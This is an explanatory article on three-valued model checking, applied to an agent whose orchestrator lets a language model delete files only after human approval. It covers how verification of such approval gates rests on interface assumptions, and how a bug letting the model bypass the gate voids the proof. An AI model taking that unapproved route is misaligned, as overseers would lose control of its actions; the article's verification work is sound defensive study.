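# Three-valued model checking for systems with unverified learned components

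## What is the problem with a neural network inside a checked system?

Three-valued model checking tests a partly known model of a system against a property and answers true, false or unknown. A true or false answer holds however the missing parts turn out, while "unknown" means that the model holds too little information to decide. The method extends ordinary model checking, which automatically checks whether a hardware or software design meets a precise specification. The three-valued method may also suit a newer kind of program built around a neural network whose behaviour nobody has verified.

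### Model checking

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, separately, Joseph Sifakis in France founded model checking, which replaces handwritten proofs about programs with a search. Until then, people who wanted certainty about a program mostly wrote proofs by hand, and even a short program might need a long proof (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009, *Model Checking*).

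The search requires the system to be represented as a finite graph. Each node is a state, which describes the relevant facts about the system at one moment, and each arrow is a transition, a single step from one state to the next. A state can have several outgoing transitions, because the next step may depend on something the model leaves open, such as what a user types. Atomic propositions are basic statements, such as "file deleted", that are true or false in each state. Logicians call such a graph a Kripke structure and write it as a triple (S, R, L), where S is the set of states, R is the set of transitions, and L is the labelling that gives every proposition a truth value in every state. By convention, every state has at least one outgoing transition, so a program that stops gets a loop from its last state back to itself.

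A program that uploads a file might have four states: idle, sending, failed and done. It goes from idle to sending. From sending, it can stay there, go to done, or go to failed. From failed it returns to idle, and once it reaches done it stays there. To check whether the upload can ever finish, the checker starts with a set containing only done and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set. This adds sending, then idle, then failed. The search stops because there are no more states to add, and since the set contains all four states, the upload can finish from any of them.

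This small calculation covers all of the program's infinitely many possible runs, while testing covers only the runs somebody tried. When a property fails, most checkers also print a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. For the property "the upload never fails", the counterexample is idle, sending, failed. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

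Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. In the branching-time version, CTL, most operators have two letters. The first is A (on all possible runs) or E (on at least one). The second is G (always), F (at some point) or X (at the next step). The operator "until" joins two statements.

| Formula | Plain reading | The upload program, starting from idle |
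|---|---|---|
| AG p | p holds in every state of every run | AG ¬failed is false |
| AF p | every run reaches a state where p holds | AF done is false: a run can stay in sending forever |
| EF p | at least one run reaches a state where p holds | EF done is true |
| EX p | at least one next step leads to a state where p holds | EX done is false, since the only next state is sending |
| A[p U q] | on every run q comes about, and p holds until it does | A[¬done U sending] is true |
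| P≥x [F p] | the probability of reaching a state where p holds is at least x | depends on the probabilities of the transitions |

The last row comes from a relative of CTL for models whose transitions have probabilities. PRISM's *Property specification*, a manual page for a probabilistic model checker, gives the example P>=1 [ F "terminate" ], which means that an algorithm eventually terminates with probability 1. This is weaker than AF. Suppose that each step from sending has a 70 per cent chance of leading to done, a 10 per cent chance of leading to failed, and a 20 per cent chance of staying in sending. The upload then finishes with probability 1, but AF done is still false because the graph contains a run that stays in sending forever, even though that run has probability zero.

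Operators also nest. AG EF done means that the program can still finish from any state it reaches. Two common kinds of property are safety and liveness. A safety property rules out something bad and usually has the form AG ¬bad. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually and usually contains AF. A single bad run refutes an AG formula and a single good run proves an EF formula, whereas proving AG or refuting EF requires knowledge of every run. This difference in how much must be known matters once part of the system is missing.

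Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the state graph. The size of the graph is usually the problem, because a system of n parallel processes with m states each can have mⁿ states. Research on model checking has mostly focused on coping with that growth.

### What a learned component changes

All of this assumes that somebody can write the graph down. For ordinary code, this is laborious but possible, because the code determines which steps can follow which. A learned component, meaning an unverified neural network inside a larger system, provides no such information to start from.

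The most important learned component here is a language model, a neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. (In model checking, "model" instead means a description of a system.) On its own, a language model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, and although it can output a request to use a tool, such as a file search, other software has to carry out the request. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action and ordinary code, called the orchestrator, carries it out. The orchestrator calls the language model, reads its output, runs the tools and feeds the results back.

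Names for this code vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) calls it a "harness" and gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". It notes that some frameworks reserve "orchestrator" for a controller that manages several agents. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses "harness", but says the loop orchestrates the interaction between user, model and tools. Here, an orchestrator surrounds one language model.

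The network's owner has all of its parameters and can run it at will, but lacks a usable description of what it will do. Such a description would let a modeller determine the network's next choice for every input without trying them all.

For some tasks, it is feasible to try every possible input. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that turns each state of a task into a prompt, runs the language model on it, and adds the states that the model's choice can lead to, until it has built every reachable state. Storm, a standard probabilistic checker, then checks the result. This works because the tasks are memoryless, meaning that the choice depends only on the current state. An agent's input normally includes the conversation so far and the output of every tool it has used, so it grows with each step and seldom repeats, and no finite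 table of trials can cover it. Another approach is to reason mathematically about the network's weights, but this is hard for a network as large as a language model.

### An agent and five questions

One example is an agent that manages someone's files. The orchestrator logs each incoming request verbatim, including any names and addresses, and then calls the language model. The language model chooses one of three actions: use a read-only tool such as file search, ask a person to approve deleting a file, or reply to the user, which closes the request. The orchestrator deletes a file only after the person approves. After a search, a refusal or a deletion, it calls the language model again with the outcome added to the input.

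Real products have similar approval steps. In Anthropic's developer documentation, the orchestrator calls an approval function when its language model, Claude, requests a tool that no earlier rule has approved. In the documentation's example, Claude tries to create and then delete a test file, and a person types y or n each time. In some configurations the orchestrator never calls this function, so someone has to check that a particular set-up allows deletion only after approval. For any irreversible effect, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends a strict check before the effect, human approval, or no language model at runtime.

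Here are five things that the owner of this agent might want to know, with a formula for each.

| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| Is every deletion approved? | AG (file deleted → deletion approved) |
| Is the raw request never logged? | AG ¬(raw request logged) |
| Can a deletion happen? | EF (file deleted) |
| Is every request eventually answered? | AG (request received → AF request answered) |
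| Does a reply never contain personal data? | AG (reply sent → ¬personal data in reply) |

An ordinary checker could answer all five if it had the whole graph. The orchestrator's code supplies most of it. But where the orchestrator calls the language model, the modeller has to put something in the graph without knowing which of the three actions will come back or what words will come with it.

### Guess, give up, or mark the gap

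One response is to guess what the language model will do. Suppose the team runs the agent on a thousand requests and the language model never outputs a delete command, so the modeller leaves that option out. The checker then correctly searches the whole of a graph in which no file is ever deleted, and finds that a deletion cannot happen. That result is true of the graph but unreliable for the agent, which may try to delete a file on request 1,001. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, lists verification over inaccurate formal models among the field's weak points. The omission can mislead in either direction, because the missing part may contain the bad states one hopes to avoid or the good states one hopes to reach (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999, *Model Checking Partial State Spaces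 with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*).

A more careful guess is that the language model may do anything on its menu at every step. A proof about all runs then carries over to the real agent, because the graph contains every run of the agent, and possibly others. But a counterexample may depend on a choice that the language model never makes, and so may a run that appears to show that a deletion is possible. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, describes this as the general limit of conservative abstractions, simplified models that may include behaviour the real system lacks: they can prove universal properties but cannot soundly refute them.

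The opposite response, giving up on verifying the whole system because its central part is unpredictable, is unnecessary. The language model in the example can affect a file only through the orchestrator, which is ordinary code. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) therefore leaves the language model's internal state out of its formal model and describes only the possible outputs: a tool call, a message to the user, or the end of a turn. This approach requires the surrounding software to be able to intercept every tool call before it takes effect. Such a condition on what a learned component can receive, output or affect is called an interface assumption, and a proof that depends on one establishes its conclusion only if the assumption is true.

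The remaining option is to mark the gap as unknown in the model and see which properties can still be decided. Suppose an outside supplier wrote the upload program's error handling and nobody has seen the code, so the modeller doesn't know where the program goes from failed. "The upload never fails" is still false, since the counterexample idle, sending, failed ends before the gap begins. "The upload can finish" is still true, by way of idle, sending, done. "Wherever the program has got to, it can still finish" is now unknown, because a failed upload can finish if the error handler returns to idle as before, but not if it hangs. Deciding this last property would require finding out what the error handler does.

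Bruns and Godefroid proved that this works in general for their models. Whenever the three-valued check of a partial model returns true or false, every more complete version of the model gives the same answer. They also considered checking only properties whose violations carry over automatically to those versions, such as "every reachable state satisfies p", but rejected this simpler approach because it rules out too many questions. With it, the owner of the file agent could find violations but could not prove that a property holds.

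### Origins

Three-valued models were first developed for kinds of missing information that did not involve neural networks. Larsen and Thomsen (1988), in *A modal process logic*, introduced what became known as modal transition systems, which separate the steps that a system must be able to take from those it may take, so that a specification can leave some decisions to the implementer. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a measuring device. One document specifies that the device polls a sensor and reports the value on request, and another that it logs every value polled. Read as complete descriptions, the two contradict each other, because the first contains no logging and the second no requests. If each can permit steps without requiring them, a single device can satisfy both. In 1999, Bruns and Godefroid addressed graphs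 too large to explore in full, using partial Kripke structures, in which the atomic propositions that label a state can be true, false or unknown. Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt (2001), in *Modal Transition Systems*, then made the 1988 models a foundation for analysing programs, where information is missing because the analyst simplifies the program on purpose. With a learned component, the missing information concerns a part that exists and runs but that nobody can describe. The same models can be used here because their definitions do not depend on why a fact is missing. Godefroid also notes that the different kinds of model are equally expressive, in that one can translate any of them into any other.

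## How can a model record what is not known?

Someone modelling a system may not know whether a statement holds in some state, or whether the system can take some step. Partial Kripke structures can mark a statement as unknown in a state, and modal transition systems can mark a step as unknown. A model of the file agent needs both marks. It also needs a way to record that the language model will do one of three things, although nobody knows which.

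### Unknown labels

A partial Kripke structure differs from an ordinary one only in its labelling L, which can return "unknown" (written ⊥) as well as true or false. In the file agent's state after a reply, L labels "reply sent" true because the orchestrator sent the reply, and "personal data in reply" unknown because the language model wrote it.

Unknown labels can also represent whole regions of a system. For graphs too large to explore in full, Bruns and Godefroid keep every explored state and add one state, s⊥, in which every proposition is unknown. Any transition from an explored state to an unexplored one is redirected to s⊥, and the only transition out of s⊥ leads back to itself.

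Suppose a search of the upload program has explored idle and sending and then run out of memory. The partial model has the states idle, sending and s⊥. Its transitions go from idle to sending, from sending to itself, from sending to s⊥, and from s⊥ to itself. The transition from sending to s⊥ replaces the two real transitions to done and failed. The model still shows that the program can start sending, but whether the upload can finish is unknown, because s⊥ might or might not be the state done.

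The state s⊥ has a loop but no transition to idle, even though a failed upload really goes back to idle. This does no harm, because s⊥ can stand for idle as well. Its labels don't contradict those of any other state, and its loop can match any step to any next state. A real run that returns to an explored state therefore corresponds to a run of the model that stays in s⊥. From then on, however, the checker can't use anything the search found out about the explored states.

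This approach loses too much information for the file agent. If everything after the language model's first choice counts as unexplored, that choice leads to s⊥, where "file deleted" and "deletion approved" are both unknown. No check could then prove that every deletion is approved, even though the orchestrator's code guarantees it. The modeller has to leave the choice open while recording what the code determines about each option.

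### Unknown steps

The modal transition systems of Larsen and Thomsen record what is not known by using two sets of transitions over the same states. A must-transition is a step that the real system can certainly take, and a may-transition is a step that it might be able to take. Every must-transition is also a may-transition. For any two states s and t, the step from s to t is therefore certainly possible if it is a must-transition, unknown if it is only a may-transition, and impossible if it is neither.

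| What the model contains | Can the system step from s to t? |
|---|---|
| a must-transition (and so also a may-transition) | yes |
| a may-transition only | unknown |
| neither | no |

When the model specifies a system that nobody has built yet, *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) calls the same three cases required, allowed and forbidden behaviour.

A must-transition is a step the system can definitely take, but despite the name, it doesn't have to take it. A state can have several must-transitions, and each run then takes one of them. *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?*, by Gurfinkel and Chechik, presents a software checker built around this distinction between real non-determinism, where a system can go either way, and a lack of information about which ways are open.

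A modal transition system, as originally defined, has action names on its transitions and no labels on its states. A Kripke modal transition system, which Huth, Jagadeesan and Schmidt introduced in 2001, can record unknowns in both its transitions and its state labels. It consists of a set of states S, a set of atomic propositions P, a set of must-transitions contained in a set of may-transitions, and a labelling L that gives each proposition the value true, false or ⊥ (unknown) in each state. Godefroid points out that the other models are special cases. If every may-transition is also a must-transition, the result is a partial Kripke structure, and if no label is unknown either, it is an ordinary Kripke structure. If there are no propositions, it is a modal transition system.

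### The file agent as a model

Six states are enough to model the file agent. In the "choosing" state, the orchestrator has called the language model and is about to act on its output. In the "waiting" state, the orchestrator has asked a person to approve a deletion.

| From | To | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| received | logged | must | the orchestrator logs every request |
| logged | choosing | must | it then calls the language model |
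| choosing | choosing | may only | the language model might search, after which the orchestrator calls it again |
| choosing | waiting | may only | the language model might ask to delete a file |
| choosing | answered | may only | the language model might reply |
| waiting | deleted | must | the person can approve |
| waiting | choosing | must | the person can refuse |
| deleted | choosing | must | the orchestrator reports the deletion and calls again |
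| answered | answered | must | the reply closes the request, and the loop marks the end |

The labels describe what has just happened. "Request received" is true only in the state *received*, and "raw request logged" only in *logged*. "File deleted" and "deletion approved" are true only in *deleted*, and "request answered" and "reply sent" only in *answered*. "Personal data in reply" is false in the first five states, where there is no reply, and unknown in *answered*.

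Six states allow 36 possible transitions, and the model contains nine. By leaving out the other 27, the modeller claims that the real agent cannot take them. For example, leaving out a transition from choosing to deleted means assuming that no output of the language model can make the orchestrator delete a file without going through the approval step. Leaving out a loop on waiting means assuming that the person always answers eventually. A more cautious modeller would add that loop as a may-transition, because people sometimes ignore approval requests.

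The two transitions out of waiting are must-transitions, even though people are hardly more predictable than language models. In the model, the person is a user of the agent who is free to press either button, and the orchestrator's code accepts both. But the language model is part of the agent, so whether it ever asks to delete a file is a fact about the agent that the owner doesn't know. If the owner had told the approver to refuse every deletion, the must-transition from waiting to deleted would be wrong.

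### One state for many conversations

The state choosing hides a great deal. The real agent's situation includes the whole conversation so far and the contents of every file, so choosing stands for an unlimited number of real states. This makes the model an abstraction, and an abstraction needs rules about when a group of real states earns a transition or a label. Godefroid gives these:

- There is a may-transition from group a to group b if at least one real state in a has a step to some real state in b.
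- There is a must-transition from a to b if every real state in a has a step to some real state in b.
- A proposition is true in a if it is true in every real state in a, false if it is false in every one of them, and otherwise unknown.

Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, use the example of a door that opens after someone enters a three-digit code. Suppose the abstraction has two states, open and closed. The door can open at the next step when only the last digit is missing, but not before anyone has entered a digit. The closed state covers both situations, so the step from closed to open is only a may-transition.

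In the file agent, the must-transition from waiting to deleted has to hold for every request that reaches a person. If the operating system refused to delete even one file, the transition would be only a may-transition. The example assumes that there is no such file.

The rule for may-transitions is harder to apply in the choosing state, because nobody knows whether any conversation would lead the language model to request a deletion. Shoham and Grumberg, in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, note that an abstraction may contain more may-transitions than the rule demands and fewer must-transitions than it permits. A modeller in doubt therefore includes the may-transition and omits the must-transition. Definite answers remain correct, and the only drawback is that more answers are unknown. This is why all three of the language model's options are may-transitions only. The same allowance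 covers both ignorance about the language model and the detail deliberately lost by grouping conversations together.

### When one model is more complete than another

Proving that definite answers still hold once the missing facts are added requires a precise definition of when one model contains more information than another. Among truth values, unknown is less informative than either true or false, and neither true nor false is more informative than the other.

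The completeness preorder extends the comparison to states of models. A state s is at most as complete as a state t, written s ⪯ t, when three conditions hold.

1. Every proposition is either unknown in s or has the same value in s and t.
2. For every must-transition from s to some s′, there is a must-transition from t to some t′ with s′ ⪯ t′.
3. For every may-transition from t to some t′, there is a may-transition from s to some s′ with s′ ⪯ t′.

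The definition refers to itself, so the conditions must also hold at the next pair of states and at every pair after that. The more complete model keeps every definite label and every must-transition, and it adds no transition that the less complete model ruled out. We can therefore make a model more complete by settling an unknown label, deleting a transition that is only a may-transition, or turning such a transition into a must-transition. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes the same two changes to transitions and calls this refinement. The all-unknown state s⊥ is at the bottom of the ordering, with s⊥ ⪯ t for every state t of an ordinary Kripke structure, and this is the formal reason its loop does no harm.

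The central theorem is that s ⪯ t holds exactly when every formula is either unknown at s or has the same value at s and t. Bruns and Godefroid stated it for partial Kripke structures, and Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models*, give the corresponding theorems for modal and Kripke modal transition systems. The theorem also holds for the modal µ-calculus, a more expressive logic that contains CTL.

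One direction is the method's basic guarantee that definite answers carry over to every more complete model. It depends on "and", "or" and "not" never reversing a definite result when an unknown input becomes definite. For example, "false and unknown" is false whichever way the unknown turns out. In the other direction, if s ⪯ t fails, some formula has a definite value at s that it does not have at t, so the comparison is no stricter than it needs to be.

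The guarantee holds only if the real agent is at least as complete as the model. Suppose a bug in the orchestrator lets a badly formed search command delete a file. The real agent then has a step from the choosing state to the deleted state, but the model has no may-transition to match it, so the third condition fails. The theorem then doesn't apply to the agent, even if the model was checked correctly.

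(The comparison is a preorder and not a partial order, because two different models can each be at most as complete as the other. Bruns and Godefroid give an example with two propositions. In both models the starting state leads to one state where both propositions are true and to another where both are unknown. One model has an extra successor where only the first proposition is known to be true, and the other has an extra successor where only the second is. Each extra successor lies between the two shared ones, so no formula can detect it.)

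A completion of a partial model is a more complete model in which every label is true or false and every may-transition is also a must-transition. The simplest completions of the file agent settle each unknown label and transition once. Each of the language model's three options can be kept or removed, but at least one must remain so that the agent has a next step, which leaves seven combinations. The reply either contains personal data or doesn't, so there are fourteen completions of this kind.

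There are also infinitely many other completions, and these matter more for a language model. The completeness preorder allows several states of a completion to correspond to one state of the partial model. For example, one completion has two copies of the state choosing, with different transitions out of them, so that the language model requests a deletion on its first turn and always replies on its second. A completion can have a separate copy of choosing for every possible conversation, because Bruns and Godefroid allow the complete system to be infinite. A definite answer from the six-state model therefore holds for a language model whose choices depend on all of its input so far.

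### One of three, but which?

The owner knows that each time the orchestrator calls the language model, the result is a search, a deletion request or a reply. The transition model so far represents these as three separate "maybes" but does not record that at least one of them must happen. A modal transition system therefore allows a completion that omits all three, leaving the agent stuck at choosing.

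The convention that every state of a complete model has an outgoing transition excludes this completion, but three-valued checking does not use that convention. For example, the formula EX EX EX true means that the agent can take three steps. From received, must-transitions lead to logged and then to choosing, but none leaves choosing. The formula is therefore unknown at received, even though it is true there in every completion that obeys the convention.

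Shoham and Grumberg found the same difficulty in a small program whose loop sets a number x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. If the abstraction records only whether x is positive, all positive values form one group. Some members leave the group (3 goes to −1) and others stay in it (4 goes to 5). The group has no must-transition because neither step is available to every member. The abstraction therefore could not prove that the program can take two steps from its start.

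They solved this by letting a must-transition lead to a set of states. A hyper-transition is a pair (s, A), where s is a state and A is a non-empty set of states. An abstraction can contain one if every real state in the group s has a step to some real state in some member of A. Different real states in s may step into different members of A. In the example, every positive number has a step into the set {positive, not positive}, so the abstraction can contain this hyper-transition and the proof succeeds. An ordinary must-transition is a hyper-transition whose set has one member.

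For the file agent, the missing fact is a hyper-transition from choosing to the set {choosing, waiting, answered}. Shoham and Grumberg call such a hyper-transition trivial because its set consists of all the states that the may-transitions lead to. It requires no new evidence about the language model, but the orchestrator must turn every possible output, including an empty or garbled one, into one of the three steps. If some outputs crash the orchestrator, the model needs a seventh state for the crash, and the set must include that state.

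A hyper-transition guarantees at least one of the listed steps and leaves open whether there are more. This suits a language model that picks its words partly at random, since the same conversation can lead to a search one time and a reply another.

The specification literature has the same idea, called disjunctive modal transition systems. *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (2014) gives an example in which a system must offer either "grant" or "work", and the implementer chooses which. Ordinary modal transition systems can't express such a requirement, as *Hennessy-Milner Logic with Greatest Fixed Points as a Complete Behavioural Specification Theory* (2013) notes, because they settle each transition separately.

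A state can have many hyper-transitions, since a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets that one might lead to. The model needs to keep only the smallest legitimate sets, because a guaranteed step into {waiting} makes a guaranteed step into {waiting, answered} redundant. For the state "choosing", there are seven sets to consider, and the owner's knowledge supports only the one with all three members.

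Adding this hyper-transition does not change the answer to any of the owner's five questions, but it helps when other evidence rules out some of the options. Suppose the orchestrator withdraws both tools after the twentieth call, so the language model can only reply. In a model with a separate state for the twenty-first call, two of the three may-transitions out of that state disappear. The hyper-transition's set then shrinks to {answered}, which makes the reply certain, whereas without the hyper-transition the remaining may-transition would show only that a reply is possible.

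### Do the different models differ in strength?

Godefroid and Jagadeesan proved in 2003 that partial Kripke structures, modal transition systems and Kripke modal transition systems are equally expressive. Their procedures translate the formulas along with the models, so every formula keeps its value.

Labels can be translated into transitions by adding a new state and, for every proposition p, an action called p. Each state where p is true gets a must-transition named p to the new state. A state where p is unknown gets only a may-transition, and a state where p is false gets neither. To turn uncertain transitions into uncertain labels, one makes two copies of every state and adds a proposition meaning "the last step was real". Must-transitions lead to the copy where this proposition is true, and the remaining may-transitions lead to the copy where it is unknown. The formula "at every next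 state, φ" then becomes "at every next state, if the last step was real, φ".

This second translation turns the file agent's six states into twelve. It preserves the answers but not always the completeness preorder. Godefroid and Jagadeesan give a more elaborate version that always preserves the preorder, but it produces 268 states from the agent's six states and seven propositions. So there are practical reasons to keep several formalisms. Godefroid and Jagadeesan recommend partial Kripke structures when the missing facts concern states, and modal transition systems when they concern steps. They argue that Kripke modal transition systems are convenient for programs that need both.

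*On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms* (Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik) compares three families of models: Kripke modal transition systems, models with hyper-transitions, and mixed transition systems, which drop the rule that every must-transition is also a may-transition. All three can describe the same collections of real systems, though some need more states or transitions than others. But under the usual way of evaluating formulas, more can be proved using models with hyper-transitions.

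In one of their examples, a hyper-transition leads to two states, "x is positive and odd" and "x is positive and even". A mixed transition system has no hyper-transitions, so the translation replaces this one with a must-transition to a broader state, "x is positive". "x is odd" is unknown in that state, so the usual rules make "x is odd or x is not odd" unknown too, although it is true in both of the narrower states. The two models describe exactly the same systems, but a formula that can be proved in the original is unknown in the translation.

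Wei and colleagues closed this gap with a different evaluation rule, which they call the reduced semantics. It counts a formula as true in a broad state if the formula is true in narrower states that together cover the broad one. They tested it on generated programs with up to 250 integer variables. For runs starting with every variable positive, it settled two properties of one program that the usual rules left unknown. With 250 variables, one property took 55 seconds to check, compared with 29 under the usual rules, and the other took 0.19 seconds, compared with 55. They based this program on Shoham and Grumberg's example, which was already known to need hyper-transitions, so the results don't show how often the gap appears in ordinary software.

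### Leaving a whole component blank

All these models assume that the modeller can at least list the possible next steps. Early in a design, even that may be impossible, because a component exists only as a name on a diagram. Menghi, Spoletini and Ghezzi (2016), in *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata*, deal with this case. A Büchi automaton is a graph that accepts or rejects infinite runs, and theirs has two kinds of state. Regular states are ordinary, while black-box states are placeholders that a developer will later replace with entire automata. In their example, a system makes two attempts to send a message, and both attempts are black boxes. A run is definite behaviour if it passes only through regular states, and merely possible behaviour if it passes through a box. (They use "completion" for something else, namely the automaton that remains after one deletes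 the boxes.)

Modeling choosing as a black box would leave too much open, because anything can happen inside a black box, for any number of steps, including the deletion of a file. Nobody can say what the file agent's language model will choose, but the orchestrator's code fixes what each choice can lead to, and the six-state model keeps that information.

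## How does the checker arrive at true, false or unknown?

A checker evaluates the parts of a formula before the whole. For AG (file deleted → deletion approved), it reads "file deleted" and "deletion approved" from the labels of each state and combines them into a value for the implication in that state. It then combines the implication's values across all the states the agent can reach. In a partial model any of these values can be unknown, so every step needs a rule for unknown inputs.

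### Combining values in one state

The checker evaluates "and", "or" and "not" using Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic, which ranks the values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true. "And" returns the lower of its two inputs, and "or" returns the higher. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged.

| One part | Other part | and | or |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
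| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

"False and unknown" is false because it would be false whether the unknown part turned out to be true or false. "True and unknown" is unknown because its value depends on the missing fact. An implication p → q means "not p, or q", so it is true wherever p is false.

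This order ranks the values by truth, whereas the completeness preorder ranks them by information. (In some later papers, ⊥ means false and ? means unknown.)

Kleene's rules determine a statement's value only from the values of its parts. "The reply contains personal data or it does not" is therefore unknown in the file agent's answered state, although it is true of any reply. The thorough semantics, a stricter definition of "unknown", avoids such results but usually takes more computation.

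### Looking one step ahead

Formulas about the next step must account for uncertain transitions as well as uncertain labels. Godefroid and Jagadeesan define AX ("for all next states") directly, and the rule for EX ("for some next state") follows by negation.

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| AX φ | φ is true in every state that a may-transition leads to | φ is false in some state that a must-transition leads to |
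| EX φ | φ is true in some state that a must-transition leads to | φ is false in every state that a may-transition leads to |

The checker marks a claim about all next steps true if it holds for every step the system might take, and false if it fails for at least one step the system can certainly take. It marks a claim about some next step true if the claim holds for at least one step the system can certainly take, and false if it fails for every step the system might take. In all other cases, the value is unknown.

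When the file agent is in the choosing state, "no next step deletes a file" is true, because its three may-transitions lead to choosing, waiting and answered, and none of these states contains a deletion. "Some next step answers the request" is unknown there, because the step to answered is only a may-transition, so it might or might not exist. In the waiting state, "some next step deletes a file" is true, since the person can approve.

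### Following whole runs

For operators that cover more than one step, the checker repeats the one-step rule. EF φ holds in a state if φ holds there or EF φ holds in some next state. AG φ holds in a state if φ holds there and AG φ holds in all next states. The checker applies these rules until no value changes, just as the search of the upload program added states until it found no new ones.

"Until" is harder, because an unknown value early in a run may turn out not to matter. To evaluate "p until q" on a run, the checker takes, for each position, the minimum of q at that position and p at all earlier ones. The value for the run is the maximum of these results. Bruns and Godefroid give an example with three states. In the first, p is true and q is unknown; in the second, p is true and q is false; in the third, p is unknown and q is true. The third position gives true, because q is true there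 and p is true at both earlier positions, so "p until q" is true on the run.

| Position of q | p at the earlier positions | q | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| first state | (none) | unknown | unknown |
| second state | true | false | false |
| third state | true, true | true | true |

The maximum is true, so "p until q" is true on this run even though q is unknown at the start. A checker that stopped at the first unknown would give a weaker answer than the model supports. If p were unknown in the second state, no later position could have a value above unknown, and the checker could stop there. The value of A[p U q] is the minimum of the values of "p until q" over all runs.

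Linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, is another common notation for properties. It uses the same temporal operators without the letters A and E, so each formula describes a single run, and the value for a whole model is the minimum over its runs. LTL has no formula for "a deletion can happen", but a user can check "no deletion ever happens" and swap true and false in the result, leaving unknown unchanged.

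### Why definite answers carry over

The preservation theorem formalizes the guarantee that definite answers carry over to more complete models. Under the theorem, if s ⪯ t, then [s ⊨ φ] ≤ [t ⊨ φ] for every formula φ, where [s ⊨ φ] is the value of φ in state s and ≤ ranks values by information.

The proof works upwards from the smallest formulas. Atomic propositions, "and", "or" and "not" are the easy cases, because the preorder keeps definite labels and these operators keep definite results. AX takes slightly more work:

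- Suppose AX φ is true at s. Any may-transition from t to some t′ has a matching may-transition from s to some s′ with s′ ⪯ t′. Since φ is true at s′, it is also true at t′. This works for every may-transition from t, so AX φ is true at t.
- Suppose AX φ is false at s. Then some must-transition leads from s to a state s′ where φ is false. The preorder gives t a matching must-transition to some t′ with s′ ⪯ t′, so φ is false at t′ and AX φ is false at t.

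The theorem promises nothing about an unknown answer, which may become true, become false or stay unknown as the model gains information.

### Two ordinary checks

An ordinary model checker can produce the three-valued answer in at most two runs, as Bruns and Godefroid showed in *Generalized Model Checking*. The pessimistic check treats every unknown label as false, and the optimistic check treats every unknown label as true.

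| Pessimistic check | Optimistic check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| false | true | unknown |
| false | false | false |

If a formula holds on the pessimistic reading, no missing fact can spoil it, and if it fails on the optimistic reading, no missing fact can rescue it. The fourth combination, true and then false, cannot occur. (In models with probabilities, a similar pair of checks gives a lower and an upper bound.)

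This works only if the formula contains no negation. For example, suppose the property is "a reply never contains personal data" and the label "personal data in reply" is unknown in the answered state. Because negation turns a pessimistic assumption into an optimistic one, a pessimistic check that reads this label as false would report that the property holds, even though the reply might contain personal data.

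To prevent this, one first pushes every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. "Not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ, or not ψ", "not AX φ" becomes "EX not φ", and two negations in a row cancel. Each proposition p then gets a partner p̄, which is true where p is false, false where p is true, and unknown where p is unknown. Replacing "not p" with p̄ removes the remaining negations. The pessimistic check now treats both "personal data in reply" and its partner "no personal data in reply" as false. No real reply could make both false, but the check needs only a safe lower estimate for each.

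Uncertain transitions need similar treatment.

| | Pessimistic check | Optimistic check |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown label counts as | false | true |
| "For all next states" covers | may-transitions | must-transitions |
| "For some next state" covers | must-transitions | may-transitions |

Godefroid gives a shorter procedure that uses only may-transitions in the pessimistic check and only must-transitions in the optimistic check. This works for formulas about all runs but not for formulas such as EF (file deleted). The pessimistic check would follow the uncertain step from choosing to waiting, reach a deletion and return true, although the language model might never output a request for one.

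A standard model checker accepts only one set of transitions, so it can't switch between two sets within a formula. Godefroid and Jagadeesan's translation removes the need to switch by turning uncertain steps into uncertain labels. It adds the proposition "the last step was real", shortened here to "real". Both checks can then use all eighteen transitions of the translated file agent. "A deletion can happen" becomes E[real U (real ∧ file deleted)], which means that some run reaches a deletion by real steps only. This formula fails in the pessimistic check, which counts the step from choosing to waiting as not real, and holds in the optimistic check, which counts it as real.

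After these changes, the checker receives an ordinary Kripke structure and formula, with nothing unknown in either, so it needs no modification. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2020) presents TOrPEDO, a verification tool built on the existing model checker NuSMV.

Three-valued checking takes little more computation than ordinary checking. For CTL, Bruns and Godefroid's algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions, as ordinary model checking does. It runs the pessimistic and optimistic checks in a single search, keeping a separate label for each check at every state and returning a pair of results at each step. Godefroid and Jagadeesan extended the result to models with uncertain transitions and to other temporal logics, showing that three-valued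 checking still has the same time and space complexity as ordinary checking.

### The five questions about the file agent

Each check starts from the state *received*, where a request has just arrived.

| Question | Pessimistic check | Optimistic check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every deletion approved? | true | true | true |
| Is the raw request never logged? | false | false | false |
| Can a deletion happen? | false | true | unknown |
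| Is every request eventually answered? | false | true | unknown |
| Does a reply never contain personal data? | false | true | unknown |

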